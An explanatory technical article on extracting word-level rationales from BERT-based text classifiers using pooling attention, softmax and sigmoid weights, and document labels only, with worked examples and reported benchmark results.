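# Extracting Rationales from Pretrained Language Models with Attention, without Rationale Labels

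## Rationales, contextual embeddings and attention weights

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. Movie reviews are a common testing ground, with two categories, positive and negative. Take an invented example:

> Spielberg's new film runs too long, but the romance was enchanting.

A rationale is the part of an input text offered as the reason for a model's prediction. For example, suppose a film review labeled positive contains the phrases "the romance was enchanting" and "runs too long". A person asked to highlight the reason for the label would probably mark only the first phrase, since the second counts against the film. A classifier that also outputs "positive" can display the same phrase as its reason. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the term to the field in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning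 for Text Categorization*. They asked people to highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see a movie or to stay away, and gave "the romance was enchanting" as one of the sample phrases.

A rationale in this sense contains only words from the input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it a highlight explanation, as opposed to an explanation that a model writes in its own sentences. Most methods first give every word or word piece an importance score, called a soft score, and then decide how high the score must be for the word to count as part of the rationale. These scores can come from attention weights, from the change in output when words are deleted, or from the gradient of the output with respect to each word's vector.

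### Document labels and rationale labels

A document label applies to a whole text, such as "positive" for the review above. Rationale labels are human markings of the words or sentences that support the correct label. Document labels don't show which of the hundreds of words in a review support the label, so a classifier trained only on them has to learn this. The methods that extract rationales from attention use only document labels for training, and researchers use rationale labels afterwards to check the extracted rationales.

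The reason is mostly that rationale labels are harder to get than document labels, which often come with the data. Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, who first assembled the movie reviews that Zaidan and colleagues marked up, kept only reviews with clearly high or low numerical ratings and turned the ratings into labels. To label rationales, someone has to read each document and mark the relevant text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used about 1.5 million beer reviews whose writers had given star ratings for appearance, smell and other aspects, but people had marked which sentence dealt with which aspect in only 994 of them.

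How much effort the markings take depends on the text and on who can read it. Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators on movie reviews. Three of them took roughly twice as long to mark a label and its supporting phrases as to mark the label alone, and the fourth took more than four times as long. The extra time is modest for five to eleven phrases per review, because a reader has to find the evidence anyway to choose the label.

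Marking all the evidence in a document costs more. For *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) paid workers $8.50 an hour to mark all the evidence in movie reviews, which took about five minutes per review. They hired medical professionals to do the same for reports of clinical trials, which took 31 minutes and cost $13 per report. At that rate, marking the dataset's 2,411 trial reports once would cost about $31,000.

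Readers also disagree about what to mark, so a set of rationale labels records one reader's reasonable choice among several. In the timing study, the annotator who highlighted the least marked about five phrases per review, and the one who highlighted the most marked about eleven. Two annotators who reached opposite verdicts on a review sometimes highlighted overlapping text to support them, such as a passage beginning "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

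Most experiments on attention-based rationales use these movie reviews, 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative, averaging 774 tokens. One of the researchers marked phrases in 1,800 of them, and *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) added markings by six more people on a sample of 100. The original guidelines allowed annotators to skip evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller markings for evaluation. In 50 exhaustively marked reviews, the evidence covers about 19% of the text, compared with 7 to 9% under the original guidelines.

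### Plausibility and faithfulness

Suppose a classifier learned from reviews in which Steven Spielberg's films mostly earned praise, and it predicts "positive" for the example because of his name. Highlighting "Spielberg" would be an accurate rationale but an unconvincing one, since a director's name doesn't make a review favourable. A reader would find "the romance was enchanting" more convincing, even though that phrase isn't why the model predicted "positive".

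Plausibility is how well a rationale agrees with what people mark or find convincing. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model used to make its prediction. The highlighted name is faithful but not plausible, and the highlighted romance is plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should evaluate the two separately, because many papers had conflated them.

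The choice of Spielberg comes from the literature. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives the name as an example of a word that a sentiment model can learn to rely on because it often appears with positive labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) reports that a trained model placed the name among genuinely positive words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, found a similar sensitivity to mentions of a film's genre.

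It is less clear how often a well-trained classifier depends on such cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns that correlate with labels, then edited each pattern out of the text and measured whether the prediction changed. Their classifiers relied on patterns such as negation words when judging whether one sentence contradicts another, but the procedure found no pattern that the models exploited for sentiment. The Spielberg classifier is therefore best treated as a possible case, and perhaps an uncommon one.

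The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because it makes the judge trust reasons the model never used.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they would trust correct predictions more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have no connection with how the model reached its output.

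Human markings can therefore measure a rationale's plausibility but not its faithfulness. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model, such as removing the highlighted words and running it again. Even these experiments are indirect, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the rationale with it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against calling a method simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so people can nearly always find a counterexample. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

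### Tokens and contextual embeddings

Before a neural network can classify a review, a program has to split the text into tokens and turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Tokens are words, punctuation marks and pieces of words. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, and its tokenizer splits any word outside that vocabulary into subwords. "Enchanting" might become "enchant" and "ing". This complicates rationale extraction slightly, because a method that scores tokens has to combine the scores of a word's pieces before it can highlight whole words.

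A pretrained encoder is a network that gives each token in a text a contextual embedding, which is a vector that depends on both the token and the tokens around it. Earlier systems commonly used one vector for a word wherever it appeared, so "runs" had the same vector in "runs too long" and in "runs for mayor". The smaller of the two main versions of BERT passes the tokens through 12 layers in turn, and its final vector for each token has 768 numbers.

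BERT acquires this ability in pretraining, which needs no document labels. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each passage of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. A developer then fine-tunes BERT for a task by adding a small output layer and continuing training on labelled examples. Devlin and colleagues report that fine-tuning took at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's specialised hardware, for any result in their paper.

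Every BERT input starts with an extra token, [CLS], that corresponds to no word in the text. Its vector takes in information from the whole input as it passes through the layers. In the usual BERT classifier, the output layer receives only the final [CLS] vector, which is a poor summary of a text until fine-tuning has adapted it to a task. The classifier outputs a label but no score for any word, so a rationale has to come from elsewhere in the network or from a part added to it.

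Contextual embeddings improve classifiers but make rationales harder to interpret. By the last layer, the vector at "enchanting" may hold information about "romance" and about the "but" that sets the praise against the complaint. A high score at that position applies to the vector, and the dispute over attention as explanation centers on how much that score reveals about the word itself.

### Self-attention and pooling attention

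In an attention layer, a neural network computes a weight for each vector and then sums the weighted vectors. The weights are usually positive and add up to one, so the result is a weighted average. A classifier built on BERT can use attention in two places.

Self-attention is the attention inside the encoder. In every layer, it computes a new vector for each token, such as "enchanting" or [CLS], as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the review. The smaller BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that compute separate sets of weights, so one review produces 144 tables of weights, each with an entry for every pair of tokens. None of these entries was trained to measure how strongly a word supports the label "positive". Extracting a rationale from self-attention therefore requires choosing which heads and layers to use and how to reduce their tables to one score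 per token, for instance by taking the weights that [CLS] assigns to the other tokens.

Pooling attention is a layer added between the encoder and the output layer. It weights the token vectors and sums them into one vector for classification, which replaces the [CLS] vector used in the standard design. Its parameters are learned from scratch while the classifier trains to predict document labels. For the example review, it produces a single weight for each token, and these weights can serve directly as soft scores. If "enchanting" receives a weight of 0.4 and "film" a weight of 0.01, the vector for "enchanting" contributes far more to the sum that the output layer receives.

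Pooling attention is therefore much simpler to turn into highlights than self-attention. It still depends on self-attention, though, because it weights the encoder's final vectors, after every layer has mixed information across tokens.

### From translation to pretrained encoders

Attention over words became prominent through machine translation. Neural systems of the time compressed a source sentence into one fixed-length vector, generated the translation from it, and did badly on long sentences. The system in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) kept a vector for each source word and computed new weights over these vectors before producing each word of the translation. The weights aligned English words sensibly with their French counterparts, even though the system was trained without word-by-word alignments. For example,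 when translating "the man" as "l'homme", the system put weight on both English words to produce "l'", which is right because the French article depends on the noun that follows.

The vectors these weights applied to were contextual from the start, although charts of the weights looked like an explanation of the translation. Bahdanau and colleagues made the vectors with a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time and carries a running state forward. Their network read the sentence in both directions, so each vector held information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on the words nearby.

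Attention soon spread to other language tasks, and by 2016 it was a familiar way of showing which words had mattered to a model. Lei and colleagues wanted a stricter guarantee and trained two networks together. The first selects words from the review, and the second predicts the ratings from those words alone. Training penalises selecting many words or scattered ones, which favours short phrases that suffice for the prediction. The ratings are the only supervision. Unselected words never reach the second network, whereas attention gives every token some weight, so a word with a low score can still affect the output.

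Researchers then began applying attention weights to contextual embeddings from pretrained encoders. ELMo, an early pretrained encoder, joined the vectors of two language models, one running left to right and the other right to left. BERT followed in 2018 with layers that use context from both directions at once. DeYoung and colleagues built a baseline that could score individual tokens for their benchmark by running a recurrent network over BERT's contextual embeddings and adding pooling attention on top.

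## Additive attention over BERT embeddings with a recurrent layer

The ERASER baseline that DeYoung and colleagues built to score individual tokens passes a text through four components in turn:

1. BERT gives each token a contextual embedding of 768 numbers.
2. A recurrent network called a bidirectional LSTM reads these embeddings in order and gives each token a new vector of 256 numbers.
3. An attention layer gives each new vector a weight and adds the weighted vectors into one.
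4. A small output network turns that single vector into a probability for each label.

The attention layer's weights are the soft scores. The classifier predicts well on movie reviews, with an F1 of 0.970 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). DeYoung and colleagues also used gradients and LIME to score words for the same trained classifier. LIME deletes random words from a text many times and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. All these scores explain the same predictions, so differences in classifier quality don't confound a comparison between them.

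### What an LSTM does

A simple recurrent network rewrites its whole running state at every step, so information from early in a long text tends to fade. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which adds a separate memory. Learned gates control how much of the memory to erase at each step, how much of the new token to write into it, and how much to pass on as output. For example, an LSTM can hold the negation from "never" in memory until it processes "funny" several words later.

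A bidirectional LSTM is a pair of LSTMs, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Each produces a vector at every token, and the network concatenates the two. In "The plot is dull", the vector at "plot" therefore combines a summary of "The plot" with a summary of "plot is dull" read in reverse. DeYoung and colleagues used 128 numbers for each direction, giving the 256 numbers per token.

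### From vectors to weights

Call the LSTM's vector for token *i* hᵢ. Additive attention first computes a raw score for each token:

> eᵢ = vᵀ tanh(W hᵢ + b)

The network learns the matrix W and the vectors b and v in training. Tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and v then combines the results into a single score. The word "additive" comes from the translation system of Bahdanau and colleagues, which added a term for the current state of the translation inside the brackets. A classifier doesn't translate, so it omits that term.

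The softmax function then turns the raw scores of a text with n tokens into weights that are positive and sum to one:

> αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ))

Finally, the layer uses the weights to combine the token vectors into one vector for the whole text:

> c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

If the raw scores for "The plot is dull" are 0.1, 0.5, 0.0 and 2.0, their exponentials sum to about 11.14, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the weights.

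| Token | Raw score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| plot | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.15 |
| is | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| dull | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |

About two thirds of the summed vector comes from the position of "dull", so a program that highlights the top-scoring word would highlight "dull".

The weights have to sum to one, so increasing one token's weight reduces the total left for the others. Raising the raw score of "dull" to 3.0 increases its weight to 0.84 and cuts the weight of "plot" from 0.15 to 0.07, although the raw score of "plot" hasn't changed. Some later designs avoid this by scoring each token separately with a sigmoid function. For the same reason, a token's weight depends on the length of the text. In a review of 774 tokens, a token with a raw score of 2.0 gets a weight below 0.01 if all the others have raw scores of 0.0, and it would need a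 raw score of about 7.3 to reach 0.66. A weight of 0.01 can therefore be negligible in a short sentence but well above average in a long review.

The weights also have no sign, so they don't show whether a phrase counted for or against the label. If the classifier labels a film review "positive" and gives a high weight to "too long", the phrase may well have counted against the label. The direction depends on what the output network does with the vector.

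The formula for the raw score varies between systems. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, used a classifier with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, instead of tanh. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a classifier for unsafe chatbot prompts that computes the raw score as wᵀhᵢ + b, with no nonlinear function. The constant b has no effect on the weights, because adding the same number to every raw score doesn't change the softmax output.

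### How document labels train the weights

The network learns its attention weights, such as the 0.66 for "dull", from the document loss alone. This loss is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Each step from the raw scores to the loss is smooth or nearly smooth, so the training program can calculate how a small change in any raw score would change the loss. It then adjusts W, b and v to reduce the loss.

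The classifier that Snell and colleagues analysed makes this easy to follow, because its output layer is linear. Each token vector has an evidence score sᵢ, which is high if that vector on its own would favour the correct label. The attention layer averages the evidence:

> z = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ

A sigmoid function turns z into p, the probability of the correct label, and the loss is −log p. Differentiating the loss shows that one small training step would push the raw score of token *k* up or down in proportion to

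> (1 − p) αₖ (sₖ − z)

A token's raw score rises if its evidence is above the current weighted average and falls if it is below. The change is larger when the classifier's probability for the correct label is well below 1, and for tokens that already have substantial weight.

In the earlier example, "The plot is dull", the correct label is "negative". At the start of training, every token might have a weight of 0.25, and the evidence scores for "negative" might be 0.0, 0.1, 0.0 and 1.9. The average is then 0.5, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.62. The expression is +0.13 for "dull" and between −0.04 and −0.05 for each of the other three words. Over many reviews, training steps like this move weight towards words such as "dull".

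This simplifies the ERASER model. Its output network has a hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, so a token's evidence depends on the rest of the summed vector. Training also can't set each raw score independently, because the same W, b and v produce the scores for every token in every text. A token's raw score still tends to rise if giving its vector more weight would lower the document loss.

The calculation assumes that "dull" already counts as evidence for "negative". Snell and colleagues argue that the network learns this link first, while the attention weights are still nearly uniform. A plain average of the token vectors is enough for the output layer to learn that "dull" often occurs in negative reviews. The attention weights then shift towards words strongly linked to the label.

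To test the idea, Snell and colleagues trained classifiers with the attention weights fixed at uniform and ranked the positions in each text by how strongly each one alone favoured the correct label. They then checked whether the position that a normally trained classifier weighted most heavily fell in the top 5% of that ranking. For IMDB film reviews it did 53% of the time, against 5% for a random choice. The figure was 65% for newsgroup posts and 39% for news articles. It was only 20% for the short texts of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, against 8% at random, though in a text of under 20 words the top 5% is a single position. When they instead froze the links between words and labels, the attention failed to learn.

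The order of events seems well supported, but the agreement is far from complete. One reason, which Snell and colleagues acknowledge, is that their account assumes information about a word mostly stays at that word's position. BERT and the LSTM both move information between positions, which makes the link between a weight and a word less clear.

Their account also explains how an attention layer can come to highlight a name like Spielberg's. Once the output layer has learned to treat the name as evidence for "positive", the attention layer learns to give it more weight.

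### What the recurrent layer is for

Although BERT's vectors are already contextual, DeYoung and colleagues ran an LSTM over them because of BERT's length limit. BERT learned position vectors for only 512 positions during pretraining, so the average movie review is too long for it.

When a text exceeds 512 tokens, the program treats the rest as a new sequence and resets the position count to zero. A review of 774 tokens becomes one sequence of 512 and another of 262. BERT encodes them separately, so self-attention can't connect a word in one with a word in the other.

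Suppose a review reads "I would have called this film a failure if the last half hour weren't so good", and the break falls after "failure". BERT encodes "failure" without the condition that reverses it. The LSTM processes the vectors of both sequences as one continuous series, so its right-to-left half can carry information about the good last half hour back across the break to "failure". DeYoung and colleagues express only a "hope" that the LSTM would learn to compensate.

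The paper reports no version without the LSTM, so the LSTM's contribution to the predictions and to the quality of the highlights is unknown. The appendix lists the settings: a dropout rate of 0.2 (the share of values that training randomly sets to zero to prevent overfitting), a learning rate of 0.00002, at most 20 passes through the training data, and updates to only the top two of BERT's 12 layers.

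The problem the LSTM was supposed to solve also arises mainly in one dataset, the movie reviews. DeYoung and colleagues ran BERT on five of the seven datasets, and texts in the other four average 327, 303, 28 and 16 tokens. Most of those texts fit into one BERT sequence, so the LSTM has no separate sequences to connect.

Some indirect evidence comes from a competition to find the toxic words in online comments. In *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, Salemi, Sabri and colleagues (2021) trained several models on human-marked toxic words and tried replacing two ordinary layers on top of the pretrained encoder with an LSTM layer. The three versions with an LSTM had F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.647, and the three without one scored between 0.646 and 0.652. The LSTM added little, but the comments averaged 35 words and never reached BERT's length limit, and the models learned from marked words, so the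 result doesn't settle whether an LSTM helps with long reviews.

#### The two datasets without BERT

Resetting the positions was not enough for the two datasets with the longest inputs. The clinical trial reports in Evidence Inference average 4,761 tokens, and the Wikipedia articles in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, average 3,583. DeYoung and colleagues could not run BERT on these and used GloVe vectors instead. GloVe gives each word the same vector of 300 numbers in every context, so in these two models only the LSTM takes context into account.

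The resulting classifiers performed poorly, with an F1 of 0.429 on Evidence Inference, which has three labels, and 0.471 on BoolQ, which has two. The BoolQ score is about what guessing would achieve. The models barely learned the tasks, so there is little for their rationales to explain.

The missing BERT embeddings are a likely cause, but the difficulty of these tasks could be another, since they are harder than judging a review. *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, using classifiers that sort Reddit posts into six mental health conditions and a control group. LSTMs with attention reached an F1 of up to 97% on BERT embeddings, but LSTMs failed to learn useful signals from static embeddings, which, like GloVe, ignore context. An LSTM can evidently make good use of the context in BERT's vectors but can't supply that context itself.

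### Attention on a frozen BERT

Salemi and colleagues also built a simpler classifier with no recurrent layer and tested whether its attention weights could be used to find toxic words. The model has BERT, an attention layer and two dense layers that output "hateful" or "not hateful". They trained it on a balanced set of 289,298 online comments, with labels for whole comments but not for individual words. Their intuition was that a model trained to recognise hateful comments would learn to put weight on the hateful words.

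The researchers froze BERT and trained only the layers above it. They had also tried fine-tuning BERT at this stage, but this made the toxic-word results worse. This is surprising because fine-tuning usually improves a classifier.

One possible explanation is that freezing BERT limits where the evidence can be. The attention layer has to find positions where BERT's vectors already hold information about insults, and those are probably the insults themselves. Fine-tuning lets BERT move that information to any position, including a comma, without hurting the prediction. The learning rate could also explain the result. Salemi and colleagues trained the upper layers with a learning rate of 0.001, 50 times the rate in the ERASER model, and a rate that high could damage BERT's pretrained weights. They report neither the size of the drop nor the learning rate they used when fine-tuning, so their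 result is a reason to test both freezing and fine-tuning rather than a general rule. DeYoung and colleagues compromised by updating two layers, but they didn't compare this with freezing or full fine-tuning.

BERT can be frozen without losing much accuracy. Mamtani and Bhure (2025), in *Pooling Attention*, tested frozen encoders on LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled for truthfulness. BERT embeddings with logistic regression, a simple classifier, outperformed neural networks, and averaging the token vectors or taking their maximum in each dimension worked well. This suggests that an attention layer on a frozen BERT is useful more for the highlights it provides than for improving predictions.

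#### How well it found toxic words

To turn weights into highlights, Salemi and colleagues averaged the weights of each word's subwords. They kept words in the top 75% of attention scores if the score was above 0.0001, then removed common function words such as "of". If the classifier judged a comment not hateful, the output was empty. The weights were learned from comment labels alone, but the finished system also relied on the human markings, only to set the two cut-offs, which were chosen by testing different combinations against them.

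F1 here combines the share of highlighted text that people had also marked with the share of marked text that the system highlighted.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random labels for each word | 0.17 |
| Words on a list of hate words | 0.332 |
| Words with negative sentiment | 0.378 |
| Words that meet either condition | 0.418 |
| Attention weights with cut-offs | 0.601 |

On the competition's own test data, the attention method scored 0.609. Highlighting every listed hate word as well as the words chosen by attention lowered the score to 0.496, which suggests that the weights carry information that a word list doesn't. Salemi and colleagues also trained a decision tree and a neural network to pick the toxic words using each word's attention score, part of speech and sentiment. These scored 0.360 and 0.354, worse than the simple cut-offs.

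The method found 78% of the single-word toxic passages but recovered only 16% of the longer ones in full. Salemi and colleagues attribute this to how the weights were distributed, since one word usually got a large weight and the rest got very little. One would expect this from a softmax, in which a larger weight for one word leaves less for the others. Their clean-up rule must have contributed too, because it removes "of" and so makes it impossible to recover all of a phrase like "piece of crap", whatever the weights are.

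Errors in classifying whole comments lowered the score even more. The classifier was right about 85% of the time, and when it missed a hateful comment it highlighted nothing. Given the true label of each comment, the same method reached an F1 of 0.808. Part of that gain comes from the competition's scoring rule, described in *SemEval-2021 Task 5* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2021). When people marked nothing in a comment, an empty output scores 1 and any highlight scores 0, so knowing which comments to leave unhighlighted is worth a full point for each one.

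The team's official entry was a different system, an ensemble trained on marked words, which scored 0.684 and came 15th of 91 teams. The winner scored 0.708 and the median team 0.676, so the attention method, at 0.609, would have landed in the lower half, but most competitors trained on the marked words. The attention method scored higher than all six systems that the overview lists as taking their highlights from classifiers trained on comment labels. Of these six, two used the attention of an LSTM without BERT and scored about 0.50. The best scored 0.599 by applying SHAP to a fine-tuned BERT. SHAP estimates each word's contribution by comparing predictions with and without it.

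BERT may not explain the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.609, because these teams also used different training data and cut-offs. Another experiment suggests that an LSTM without BERT can do better than 0.50. Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022), in *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, trained a bidirectional LSTM with attention on comment labels and got an F1 of 0.577 on a related set of 11,000 comments. The same kind of network trained directly on marked words scored 0.589. Adding 80,000 comments with labels but no marked words raised the attention method's score to 0.588. When comment labels are plentiful, marking individual words may therefore help this type of network little. The best system in that study, a pretrained encoder trained on marked words, still scored higher, at 0.630.

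### Recent classifiers with the same layers

Developers still combined BERT, an LSTM and attention in 2025 and 2026, often to classify social media posts. One reason is training time. In *Mental Multi-class Classification on Social Media*, the attention LSTMs on BERT embeddings trained 2 to 3.5 times faster than full transformers and came close to their accuracy.

Explanation is another reason developers give, but they don't always use the attention weights for it. Zia and Malik (2026) built nearly the same stack as the ERASER model in *An Explainable DistilBERT–BiLSTM–Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection*, but used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Their attention layer produces a weight for every token, yet they explain predictions with LIME. They show LIME's output for a handful of posts, observe that the most influential words are insults, and conclude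 that the model's decisions match human intuition.

A few posts in which an insult stands out are weak support for the explanations. Zia and Malik didn't compare the highlighted words with human markings or delete the words to see whether the predictions changed. The examples also don't show how the method behaves on sarcasm or on hateful posts without a slur, which Zia and Malik say the classifier tends to miss.

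Their experiments also don't show what each layer contributes, and they never tested the model without the LSTM. On a dataset of about 24,800 tweets, the model scored an F1 of 93.65% without attention, and the full model scored 96.78%. The full model also used SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of rarer categories, so the gain could come from either change. The only other version with attention had two LSTM layers and no SMOTE, and it scored 92.92%, slightly below the model without attention. The stated test share, 15% of the dataset, would be about 3,700 tweets, but the reported test results cover 6,989 examples, split almost exactly evenly between hateful and not hateful. Some of these examples are apparently artificial, which makes the 96.78% hard to compare with other results.

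*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* also separates the attention layer from the explanation. Its pooling attention operates directly on a transformer's vectors, with no LSTM, and feeds only the classifier. A separate output is trained to mark the words that explain the decision.

Other designs do treat the weights themselves as the explanation. *SleepDepNet* describes a classifier for signs of poor sleep and depression that runs an attention LSTM alongside a transformer, partly to improve interpretability. It gives "can't sleep" and "feeling drained" as examples of phrases that should receive high weight. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) replaces the formula for the raw score with a second recurrent layer, so that a word's weight can depend on the words to its left and right. It treats the resulting weights as the explanation. Unlike the ERASER baseline, this model trains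 on explanation as a separate task alongside classification.

*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) uses human markings as the standard for the attention weights, which Zia and Malik's examples lack. Its authors kept the LSTM for a different reason from DeYoung and colleagues. They first looked for a single layer or head in BERT-like models whose attention people would find plausible, but saw "little hope" of finding one and returned to an attention layer on top of a bidirectional LSTM.

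## Training attention scores to act as word labels

Word labels are separate yes-or-no decisions for each word. The softmax weights in the ERASER baseline are a poor source of these labels because each weight is only relative to the other tokens in the same text.

Suppose the task is to find the words that express uncertainty in scientific papers. "Tests confirmed viral infection" has none, but softmax still distributes a total weight of one over its four tokens. Each token gets a weight of 0.25 whether every raw score is −3 or every raw score is +3. A sentence with no relevant words can therefore get the same weights as one in which every word is relevant, and no cut-off can separate the two.

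Rei and Søgaard (2018), in *Zero-shot Sequence Labeling*, changed the attention layer so that its scores could serve as word labels. Sequence labelling means giving every token a label, and "zero-shot" here means that the training data has no word labels. They point out that softmax suits translation, because the exponential function favours a single position and a word often has a single counterpart. But a sentence can contain several uncertain words or none, and some expressions of uncertainty have separate parts, such as "either … or".

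### A separate score for each token

Their layer computes a raw score eᵢ for each token much as additive attention does, then passes it through a sigmoid function:

> uᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−eᵢ))

The result is a soft score between 0 and 1. A raw score of −3 now gives 0.05 and a raw score of +3 gives 0.95, regardless of the other tokens' scores. The natural cut-off is 0.5, which corresponds to a raw score of zero.

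The classifier still needs weights that sum to one, since otherwise a long sentence would produce a larger vector than a short one. The layer therefore divides each score by the total, but only for pooling:

> αᵢ = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

If the four tokens in "May indicate viral infection" score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the scores add up to 2.0, so the pooling weights are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. A program that applies the cut-off to the scores marks "may" and "indicate", but one that applies the same cut-off to the weights marks nothing.

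Rei and Søgaard credit an earlier paper, Shen and Lee's *Neural Attention Models for Sequence Classification* (2016), with showing that sigmoid attention could also improve classification. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues later tried the sigmoid inside the encoder in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), and found that it performs as well as softmax when properly normalised.

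Dividing by the total also cancels the overall size of the scores. Scores of 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01 produce the same weights as 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and so the same document vector and prediction. The document loss is therefore the same for both sets, and training on that loss alone might rank the words well but leave every score below 0.5.

### The minimum and maximum losses

Rei and Søgaard added two losses to bring the scores into a useful range. Both need only the document label y, which is 1 for a positive text (one that contains what the classifier is trained to detect, such as uncertainty) and 0 for a negative one.

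> Minimum loss = (lowest score − 0)²
>
> Maximum loss = (highest score − y)²

The minimum loss pushes the lowest score in every text towards 0. The maximum loss pushes the highest score towards 1 in a positive text and towards 0 in a negative one. Training multiplies both losses by 0.01, a factor that Rei and Søgaard chose in development experiments, and adds them to the document loss.

Here are the losses for scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, first if the sentence is labeled "uncertain" and then if it is labeled "certain".

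| | Positive text (y = 1) | Negative text (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum loss | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| Maximum loss | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Sum | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Sum × 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0082 |

The attention scores already fit the positive text, so training barely changes them. They are badly wrong for the negative text, where the high scores cause almost all of the loss.

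The maximum loss constrains the scores in a negative text much more tightly than those in a positive one, because if the highest score is 0, all the others must be 0 too. Training repeatedly lowers whichever token's score is highest, until no token has a high score. In a positive text, one high score and one low score are enough to satisfy the maximum and minimum losses, so the document loss has to determine the scores of the remaining words.

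The losses rest on the assumptions that some but not all words in a text are evidence, and that a text contains evidence only if its label is positive. The maximum loss also relies on every positive text containing at least one word of evidence. In a follow-up paper, *Jointly Learning to Label Sentences and Tokens* (2018), Rei and Søgaard acknowledge that the assumptions "are not always true".

### Results with an LSTM

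Rei and Søgaard tested the layer on a bidirectional LSTM, without a pretrained encoder. The LSTM's inputs were GloVe vectors combined with vectors built from each word's characters. They trained the network to detect uncertain sentences in biomedical papers, sentences with errors in essays by learners of English, and positive or negative tweets. For each task, they compared the word scores with human markings that they had not used in training.

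They compared the attention scores with three other methods:

- The gradient method marks words whose gradient is unusually large for the sentence.
- The frequency method uses no neural network. It scores a word by how often it, and short phrases containing it, occur in positive sentences rather than negative ones.
- The supervised tagger is an LSTM trained directly on marked words, which gives a rough upper limit.

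The main measure is mean average precision (MAP), which is higher when a method ranks the words people marked above the others. If people marked two words in a sentence and the scores rank them first and third, the precision is 1/1 at rank one and 2/3 at rank three, so the average precision is 0.83. MAP is the mean of the average precision over texts, given here as a percentage.

| Method | Uncertainty | Learner errors | Negative tweets | Positive tweets |
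|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 81.78 | 37.75 | 44.15 | 47.64 |
| Gradients, same attention model | 80.38 | 44.52 | 50.96 | 53.89 |
| Attention scores | 87.86 | 47.79 | 54.37 | 56.45 |
| Supervised tagger | 96.54 | 59.13 | 67.70 | 67.41 |

The attention scores beat the gradients on all four tasks. Both explain the same trained classifier, so the difference can't come from one network being better at the task. But the margin is modest. On learner errors, gradients from a plain LSTM without attention reached 46.12, 1.67 points below the attention scores. The frequency method also beat the gradients on uncertainty, probably because a few words such as "may" and "might" account for much of the uncertainty.

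The gap is much larger when each method has to select which words to mark. On uncertainty, the attention scores had an F1 of 73.26%, about 93% of the supervised tagger's 79.08%, while the gradients had an F1 of 16.18%. The gradients found 71% of the correct words, slightly more than the attention scores did, but only 9% of the words they marked were correct, compared with 77% for the attention scores.

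The cut-off probably explains most of this. Gradients have no natural cut-off, so Rei and Søgaard marked words whose gradient was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the sentence's average. This rule often marks a word even when a sentence has nothing to mark, and only about 19% of sentences in biomedical papers contain an expression of uncertainty. With sigmoid scores, every word can stay below 0.5, which leaves the sentence unmarked.

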